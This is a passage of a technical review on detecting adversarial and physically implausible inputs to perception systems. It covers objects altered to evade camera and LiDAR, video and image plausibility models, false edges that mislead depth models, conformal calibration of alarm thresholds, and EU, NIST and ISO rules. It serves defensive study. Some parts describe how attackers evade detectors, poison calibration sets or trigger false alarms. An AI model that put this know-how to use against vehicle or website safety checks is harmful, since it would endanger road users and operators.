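Combining sensors works as a defence only if at least one of them leads to the right answer. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single object can mislead both sensors. They slightly altered the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones, so that software using both camera and LiDAR data failed to detect them.

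Two open-source driving systems failed to detect the altered objects in more than 90% of tests. Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed an object and drove past it with a real LiDAR. The LiDAR's software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with real sensors, camera and LiDAR detection both missed the object in 85–90% of positions. In a simulator, a car crashed into an altered cone in all 100 runs but never into a normal one.

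The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the software. But objects designed to evade one system also evaded another about 75% of the time, so keeping the software secret would offer only limited protection.

No test of agreement between the sensors can flag such an object, because it is real and both sensors record it correctly. It reflects light and laser pulses normally, has a proper shadow in the point cloud, and stays in the same place from one scan to the next. Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 check only objects that the software has reported, so they never examine this one. Chengzeng You and colleagues note that 3D-TC2 will miss a hidden object that is consistent over time.

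The system wrongly concludes that the road is clear, and a different check could in principle test that conclusion directly. If the LiDAR records a group of points half a metre above the road and no reported object accounts for them, the road can't be clear, whatever the object is. The check would have to tolerate some unexplained points, because spray, exhaust fumes and blowing leaves can also return laser pulses, so it might miss a small object.

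## Models that learn to judge physical plausibility

The physical checks so far mostly test laws that people have written down, such as the rule that light travels in straight lines. Each check covers one law and needs its own assumptions and tolerance. Another approach is to train a model on ordinary videos until it can predict what comes next, and then flag inputs it predicts badly. Engineers then don't have to state any laws, but they can't be sure which regularities the model has learned.

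### Surprise as prediction error

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested this approach with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video frames into features, and a predictor, which estimates the features of a missing part of a video from the rest. Training hides large blocks of each video and adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce the predictor's error.

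To measure surprise, the researchers give the trained model the frames up to time t and compare its prediction with what follows:

surprise(t) = ‖P(E(frames up to t)) − E(frames after t)‖

where E is the encoder, P the predictor and ‖·‖ the distance between two lists of features. Because the error is in features and not in pixels, details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind, need not count towards it.

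The usual test of surprise, the violation-of-expectation test, comes from research on infants, whose gaze can show that an event has surprised them. Researchers show the model two clips that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side in one clip but never reappears in the other. The model gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

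V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. On all three benchmarks, a model that predicts pixels and two large models that answer questions about videos, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

The results also depend on the kind of violation. The table compares a smaller version of V-JEPA with untrained networks of the same design. The untrained networks can score above 50% if the clips in a pair differ in some simple visual way.

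| Violation | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object disappears or appears | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| An object stays up without support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| An object defies gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| An object defies inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour, objects that pass through each other or impossible collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate is too low for collisions and that such interactions are rare in the training videos. The model also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. The researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave the highest accuracy for each property, so all these scores are best cases.

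### From pairs to single clips

A detector in use receives one clip, not a matched pair, and has to compare the clip's surprise with a fixed threshold. This is harder because some ordinary scenes are much less predictable than others. Suppose a model's average surprise is 1.0 for a possible clip of a quiet room and 1.2 for the impossible version, and 2.0 and 2.2 for the corresponding clips of a busy street. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the AUROC is only 75% because the possible street clip has a higher surprise than the impossible room clip. A threshold low enough to catch both impossible clips would also flag the possible street clip.

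Averaging surprise over a whole clip can also hide a brief violation. If surprise is 1.0 at 29 moments and 2.5 at one, the average is only 1.05. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) shows examples in which the surprise of several V-JEPA models rises and falls in much the same way for both clips of a pair, whether or not the models judged the pair correctly. It concludes that accuracy based on average surprise is "highly sensitive to noise".

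Garrido and colleagues found that a clip's highest surprise works better than its average surprise for classifying single clips. With this score, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online on every property in IntPhys. However, one unpredictable but harmless moment, such as a camera flash, could trigger a false alarm.

### A harder benchmark

The good results on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses photorealistic clips made in a game engine, with complex lighting, moving shadows and objects that hide one another. Its 506 pairs of clips test whether a model expects objects to keep existing when hidden, stay solid, follow continuous paths and keep their properties. An ending that is possible in one clip is impossible in another, so a model can't succeed by preferring certain endings.

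Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, list these scores:

| | Pairs right on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% |
| People | 96.4% |

V-JEPA was therefore close to chance on the new benchmark, despite its 98% on the old one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 62.4% on clips from moving cameras and 54.8% on those from fixed ones, so camera movement is not an obvious explanation for the low score. Newer models that answer questions about videos may do better than the two in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025.

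### A signal in models trained on still images

GEOPHYS uses four image encoders trained only on still images, without physics supervision, and does not predict video. Each encoder turns every frame into a feature vector z_t, so a video becomes a path through feature space. Internò and colleagues expected ordinary motion to produce a fairly smooth path and a physical violation to produce a jump or a bend.

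If v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t is the step from one frame to the next, the five measurements are

- the variation in the length of the steps;
- the average angle between one step and the next;
- the variation in that angle;
- the average of ‖v_{t+1} − v_t‖², which they call acceleration;
- the average error of a simple linear prediction of the next vector from the previous ones.

For example, the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) has equal steps, no turn and zero acceleration. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the steps still have equal length, but the path turns by 90° and the squared magnitude of the acceleration is 2.

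For each encoder, GEOPHYS uses the measurement that worked best on a separate set of clips. The two DINO encoders use the variation in angle, CORnet-S uses the variation in step length, and VOneNet uses acceleration. CORnet-S and VOneNet are modelled on the primate visual system. The table gives the share of pairs each method got right on IntPhys 2 and on LikePhys, a set of 650 computer-generated pairs in 12 kinds of scene.

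| Method | LikePhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv3 features | 62.4% | 55.5% |
| GEOPHYS, one encoder | 77.6–80.8% | 58.8–61.7% |
| GEOPHYS, majority of four encoders | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| GEOPHYS, most confident encoder | 98.3% | 93.3% |

The LikePhys results are good evidence that the shape of the path contains useful information, because a single encoder clearly beat both the linear classifier and 12 video generators, which scored 39–56%. But Internò and colleagues chose each encoder's measurement using LikePhys clips. On IntPhys 2, a single encoder was only about 10 percentage points better than guessing.

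The 93.3% on IntPhys 2 needs more caution. The four encoders are right on 60.5% of pairs on average, so for the most confident one to be right on 93.3%, the encoders would have to be right only about half the time, no better than chance, whenever they were not the most confident. That is possible but would be a remarkable coincidence. Random guessing would score 15/16, or 93.8%, if a pair counted as right whenever any of the four encoders was right. The majority result of 77.5% is also uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by difficulty gives about 69%.

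With a single threshold for all clips, the most-confident rule reached an AUROC of 90% on LikePhys and 82% on IntPhys 2. Single encoders reached 57–61% on IntPhys 2.

### What a smooth path can miss

Internò and colleagues claim only that the shape of the path correlates with plausibility, not that the encoders represent physics. Their finding that the measurements are the same when a video runs backwards shows the difference. By these measurements, a film of a smashed cup putting itself back together would be as plausible as the original.

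The other finding comes from a comparison with recordings of brain activity. In clips where one object went behind a screen and two came out, CORnet-S's step length rose after the objects reappeared, and so did a brain signal that reflects how many objects a person is keeping track of. But while the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high and CORnet-S's step length fell almost to zero. The encoder processes each frame separately and has no memory of what is behind the screen.

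A preference for smooth paths can also become a preference for clips with little movement. Internò and colleagues used GEOPHYS to choose the best of 16 videos from the generator MAGI-1. This raised the generator's average score for matching real recordings from 50.0% to 64.5%, compared with 72.9% for a perfect choice. But a standard measure of movement fell from 0.096 to 0.040. Internò and colleagues interpret this drop as the removal of false movement. That is probably part of the explanation, because perfect choices also had less movement than average. But they scored 0.066, clearly higher than the videos GEOPHYS chose.

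### Ten ways to break a rendered scene

Another way to build a judge of plausibility is to train it on labelled violations. Esfahani and colleagues created their benchmark for this with a program that simulates how light travels through a scene. It contains 500 scene families, each with one clean image and ten images that break a physical rule, for a total of 5,500. The ten violations are:

- **Shadows:** a shadow falls in the wrong direction, doesn't match the light on the object, or is missing, either entirely or only where the object touches the ground.
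- **Reflections:** a reflection is missing, has the wrong angle or shows the wrong object.
- **Highlights:** a bright spot is in the wrong place on a shiny surface.
- **Support and depth:** an object floats, or a farther object hides a nearer one.

Three vision-language models were trained on 300 of the families to decide whether an image breaks a rule, name the violation, mark the affected region and explain the problem. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B flagged 98% of clean images.

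Each of the three test sets contains 50 new families. The standard set resembles the training images, and the second has new shapes, materials and lighting. The third has scenes that look like those in training, but the researchers constructed the violations differently. For instance, they can make a shadow fall in the wrong direction by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering, and training includes only one of these methods.

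The table gives the results for LLaVA. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so each label counts equally. The last column shows how well the marked region overlaps the true one.

| Test | Violation or not (macro-F1) | Naming the violation (macro-F1) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| New appearance | 86.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| New construction | 77.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
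| People, standard | 96.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |

On the standard set, LLaVA detected 99.6% of the violations but also flagged 14.2% of the clean images. This false alarm rate is imprecise because the set contains only 50 clean images, of which about seven were flagged. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 26%. Even if the 14.2% rate is accurate, only about 7% of the model's flags would be correct when 1 image in 100 breaks a rule. Accuracy on the benchmark doesn't reveal this problem because the set has ten violations for every clean image, so a program that flags everything is right 90.9% of the time.

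### Physics or traces of the renderer

Esfahani and colleagues conclude that LLaVA learned useful physical categories but also relied heavily on traces left by the editing that created the violations. Pasting in a shadow can leave a faint boundary, and removing one can leave a bright rim or an unusually smooth patch. A model can learn to recognise these marks without learning anything about light, and it will fail when another editing method leaves different marks.

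The main evidence is that the new construction lowered the macro-F1 for naming violations by 23.2 percentage points, twice the 11.6 points for the new appearance. Several other explanations are possible:

- *Chance.* The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 2.6 points either way, far too little to account for the drop.
- *Unfamiliar scenes.* These can explain the drop for the new appearance, but the scenes with newly constructed violations look like the training scenes.
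- *Confusion between similar labels.* This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also got worse at deciding whether an image contained any violation at all.
- *Harder violations.* The new methods may produce errors that are simply more difficult to see. The researchers matched the size of the affected region and the strength of the change, but this doesn't guarantee that the errors are equally obvious.

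The most serious rival explanation is that the newly constructed violations are harder to detect. People looked only at images from the standard set, so we can't tell from their scores whether the new violations are harder for them too. Swapping the two construction methods between training and testing would also help distinguish the explanations. If one method produced harder violations, the drop should mostly disappear after the swap. A model that had learned the traces of one method should still do badly on the other.

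Scores also differ widely between types of violation, which the averages don't show. In an earlier pilot, LLaVA had an F1 score of 99.7% for floating objects but never correctly identified an incorrect occlusion order or a shadow that didn't match the light. Esfahani and colleagues say it mistook the occlusion errors for floating objects. The published scores don't fit that explanation, since labelling all 150 occlusion images "floating" would have lowered the F1 score for floating objects to about 66%.

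Results on real edited images suggest that much of what LLaVA learned was specific to the benchmark. After training only on the rendered scenes, its marked regions overlapped the true ones by 22.7% on PICABench, a set of questions about physical errors in edited photographs. Extra training on 20,000 edited images raised this to 34.8%, still far below the 60.5% on the standard rendered set.

A model that recognises editing marks may still help find edited pictures, but it could miss an impossible image without such marks, such as one from a generator that draws the whole scene at once.

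### False edges and false depth

The models described so far were meant to judge plausibility. In *Geometric Collapse*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that estimate depth from a single image learn to reject implausible evidence without being trained to do so. Depth models rely on edges because an edge often marks where one object ends and another, farther away, begins. But a painted line or a reflection also produces an edge, without any change in depth.

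The Scrambled Edges test takes the 15 largest edge segments in a photograph, rotates each by up to 60°, moves it by up to a quarter of the picture's width and height, and draws it as a dark line. A model that recognised the lines as marks on the surfaces would predict almost the same depth as it did without them.

They compared the change in predicted depth with the change caused by random noise of equal overall strength. As a further control, they altered the original edges without moving them. The table gives the results for 1,449 indoor photographs as multiples of the effect of noise.

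| Depth model | Original edges altered in place | Edges moved and turned |
|---|---|---|
| MiDaS v2.1 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| MiDaS DPT | 1.31 | 2.34 |
| Depth Anything v1 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.71 | 3.20 |

The false edges had a much larger effect than the control, so their positions and directions matter, not only their contrast. On street scenes, the effect ranged from 1.21 to 2.48 times that of noise. Two depth models that work like image generators were less sensitive, with effects 1.55 and 1.11 times that of noise. The false edges disrupted SAM, which divides an image into regions, no more than noise did, so the weakness doesn't extend to every vision task.

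Zhang and colleagues call the false structures "phantom walls". For MiDaS DPT, the predicted depth changed across the false edge at about 36% of the affected pixels. The model also lost real boundaries, and its F1 score for edges in the depth map fell from 0.289 to 0.141. The alterations are strong and cover about 36% of the picture, and they are presented by Zhang and colleagues as a diagnostic test rather than a realistic attack.

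### Why later repair is limited

The false edges also changed the predicted depth elsewhere in the picture. For MiDaS DPT, 46.7% of the error was outside the altered area. Even replacing the depth inside that area with the model's original prediction, which requires knowing exactly where the alterations are, removed only 47% of the error.

A practical defence must work without being given the locations of the false edges. The best one that Zhang and colleagues tested checks the edges for consistency after the model makes its prediction. It removed 26.4% of the error on Depth Anything V2, but 24.2% when combined with another method.

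Comparing successive frames may not reveal the problem either. If the camera's movement is known, the predicted depth determines where each point should appear in the next frame, and a check can compare the colours at the two positions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 750 pairs of street images, using the unaltered colours and excluding the altered area. When the input contained false edges, the colour error for MiDaS DPT fell by 2.3%, although the disagreement between the depths predicted for the two frames rose by 89%. A detector based on colour would therefore have rated the false depth as slightly more consistent than the original.

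Comparing the depths directly would have exposed the error in MiDaS DPT but not in Depth Anything V2, where the disagreement fell by 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should instead check whether an edge is plausible before using it to estimate depth. They did not train such a model, and they warn that adding scrambled edges to the training images would mainly teach a model to ignore that pattern.

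## Setting thresholds and acting on alarms

To use a detector's score, engineers need to choose a threshold and decide what the system should do when an input crosses it. They can choose the threshold with conformal calibration, which limits false alarms no matter how the detector computes its score.

### Conformal calibration

Engineers first collect n trustworthy inputs that played no part in training the detector, and compute their scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, then give each new input x a p-value:

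p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as S(x)) / (n + 1)

Here "extreme" means high, since a high score marks a suspect input. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most t, the false alarm rate the engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and t is 5%. The detector flags a new image if at most four calibration images score at least as high. If the new image is also trustworthy and exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore lands in the top five, causing a false alarm, 5% of the time. Ties can only lower this rate.

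With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits how strict the threshold can be. A false alarm rate of 0.01%, roughly the rate needed in the earlier base-rate example, requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, the detector would flag only images that score higher than all of them.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 99 images and a target of 5%, about one calibration set in 20 gives an actual false alarm rate above 9%. With 9,999 images, about one in 20 gives a rate above roughly 5.4%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a given calibration set with a chosen probability, but these can make the detector less sensitive. For example, to be 95% sure of staying below 5% with 99 images, engineers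 would have to aim for an average false alarm rate of 2%.

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything. Even a detector that scores images at random can be calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, but it will then catch only 5% of bad inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which calibrates a failure monitor for robots in this way, explains that guaranteeing detection would require examples of failures or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations are like.

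With such examples, engineers can calibrate the threshold on positive cases instead. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this so that, with a chosen probability, the monitor detects every positive moment in a new recording. The guarantee requires the new recording to be exchangeable with the old ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for a recurring fault, but an attacker who knows the threshold can deliberately produce something different.

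The limit on false alarms also fails if conditions change. Suppose the scores of trustworthy images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate. If fog raises all the scores by 1, the rate becomes 26%. Engineers can recalibrate on foggy images, but only after collecting some and confirming that they are trustworthy.

### Controlling the share of false flags

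A website that checks images in batches can limit the share of its flags that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m images and a target q:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k images with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

In a batch of 1,000 images with a target of 10%, flagging 20 images requires the twentieth p-value to be at most 0.002.

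*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new image looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average, but that Fisher's method, a common test of whether a batch contains any outliers, does not. When a large batch has three times as many images as the calibration set, Fisher's method raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

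*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives limits on the share of flags that are false alarms. These limits hold for every threshold at once, so an operator can choose the threshold after seeing the batch.

A procedure that controls the false discovery rate at 10% may still flag something in up to 10% of clean batches, because a batch with no flags counts as having no false ones. If only 1 batch in 100 contains a bad image, about ten of the other 99 may produce flags, all of them false, so the long-run share of correct flags can be well below 90%.

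### Combining frames

A camera system can wait for several alarms before it responds. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the frames are independent, the chance of at least three false alarms in five frames is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

At 30 frames a second, this is still about 125 alarms an hour if the system checks the latest five frames each time a new one arrives. Some of these alarms come from overlapping groups of frames, and grouping them leaves about 69 separate episodes an hour, more than one a minute.

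The three-out-of-five rule also affects detection. If the detector catches 95% of bad frames, the rule will almost always trigger an alarm when all five frames are bad. If it catches only 39%, as the verifier in *Learning to Verify* does under adaptive attack, the rule lowers detection to 30%.

In real video, neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so their scores are not independent. If low sun on a wet road raises the score in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose difficult scenes make up 5% of driving time, and the detector flags 80% of their frames but only about 1% of the others. The false alarm rate per frame is still 5%. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of scene, the three-in-five rule lowers the rate only to 4.7%, or about 5,100 alarms an hour.

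This dependence also undermines calibration on single frames. The 108,000 frames in an hour of video may all come from the same road in the same weather. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead calibrates its failure monitor for robots on whole successful runs. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the method limits the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm, however strongly the frames within a run depend on one another.

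A simple version for cars would use the highest score from each drive. With 99 calibration drives of an hour each and a target of 5%, about one new drive in 20 would contain a false alarm. However, the 99 hours of video provide only 99 calibration scores, and a frame would raise an alarm only if it scored higher than every frame in 95 of those drives. With such a high threshold, the detector may miss many bad inputs.

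### Combining detectors

A system may run separate detectors for unfamiliar images, adversarial examples and physical inconsistencies. If any one of them can raise the flag, their false alarms add up. With k independent detectors, each with a false alarm rate F, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − F)^k

If each detector has a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one rejects an ordinary image is 14% with three detectors, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Together, the three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested needlessly rejected 31% of ordinary images.

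Requiring more detectors to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to hide a bad input. The table assumes three independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detectors needed for a flag | False alarm rate | To hide a bad input, an attacker must evade | To cause a false alarm, an attacker must trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | All three | One |
| Any two | 0.7% | Two | Two |
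| All three | 0.01% | One | All three |

If three detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate and their errors are not independent, the combined rate may be anywhere from 5% to 15% when any one of them can raise the flag. Engineers can keep the combined rate at or below 5% by setting each detector's rate to a third of that. They can also merge the three scores into one and calibrate it on fresh images, which accounts for any overlap in the detectors' errors. Calibrating only one detector does not control the false alarm rate of the combination. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* pairs its calibrated monitor with a vision-language model and makes no claim about the false alarm rate of the two together.

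### Responding to a flag

The right false alarm rate depends on what the system does next.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | One missing answer | A moving car still needs to know what is on the road |
| Rely on another sensor | Loss of some good information | The other sensor may be wrong too |
| Slow down | Lost time, and a risk of being hit from behind if the braking is hard | May come too late for a nearby object |
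| Ask a person | Someone's time, often minutes | Too slow for live driving, and people can review only so many flags |

Let q be the share of flags that are correct, B the harm that a response prevents when the flag is correct, and C its cost when the flag is false. Responding is worthwhile on average if

B / C > (1 − q) / q

If one flag in ten is correct, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct one is more than nine times the harm caused by a false alarm. If only 0.2% are correct, as in the base-rate example, it has to be more than 500 times as great. Hitting a pedestrian may well be 500 times as bad as braking needlessly once, but a car that brakes for 5,400 false alarms an hour can't be driven.

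A system can therefore respond in stages. A car might first compare a suspicious camera image with the LiDAR, a check with almost no downside, and brake only if doubt remains. If the check rules out 99% of the false alarms, 54 an hour remain. That is far too many for hard braking but might be tolerable if the car only slows slightly.

Human review suits slower systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. Most of the attackers' methods were simple, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. If each review took a minute, the analysts would have spent about 46 minutes for each adversarial example, though some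 of the other cases may have needed review anyway.

### Attackers who want an alarm

An attacker may want to trigger the detector, for example to make a car brake, to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, or to make the system discard a real pedestrian as a ghost. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability attack" for an attack that stops people from using a system reliably. In one early case, researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages.

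An attacker who triggers alarms on purpose gains less if each alarm causes less disruption. A car that slows down slightly and keeps treating the flagged object as real is a less attractive target than one that brakes hard or ignores the object. A website can limit how many reviews one account can trigger.

Attackers can also exploit recalibration. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for industrial control systems that engineers retrain on recent data because the equipment's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal. The same could happen to a vision detector whose threshold is set from recent scores. If an attacker slips 600 high-scoring images into a calibration set of 10,000, a threshold meant to flag the top 5% will miss any input that scores below most of those images.

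### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Two paragraphs are especially relevant to detectors:

- Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
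- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attackers. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

In the instructions for use, providers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. But Article 15 does not set a detection rate, false alarm rate or perturbation budget, or require a separate detector. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will inform the forthcoming standards.

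The duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new dates are

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some biometric systems;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

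Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to a car's vision system, because road vehicles belong to Section B of Annex I, where only a few other articles of the Act apply. The original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), instead amended the EU's vehicle regulations so that future rules under them must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account. The 2026 regulation moves machinery to Section B as well, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. A factory camera that only checks the quality of parts, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component.

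### Guidance from NIST and ISO

The NIST guide is voluntary. Like Tramèr, it warns that detecting adversarial inputs is not an easy alternative to classifying them robustly, and it recommends testing every defence against strong adaptive attacks. The three defences it considers most promising are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image) and formal verification. All three aim to make the classifier's answers robust rather than to detect attacks. The guide does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because this depends too much on the application.

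The main document on AI safety for cars is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024), which applies to vehicles in series production. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It covers both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned detector can fall within its scope.

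The ISO specification gives guidance on threshold design, safety measures during operation and collecting data from vehicles in use. But according to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements. Under the specification, each project makes its own documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a detector, that case would have to justify the false alarm rate together with the car's response, because a rate that is acceptable when alarms only slow the car slightly may be dangerous when they trigger emergency braking. ISO has listed the specification for revision since February 2026.
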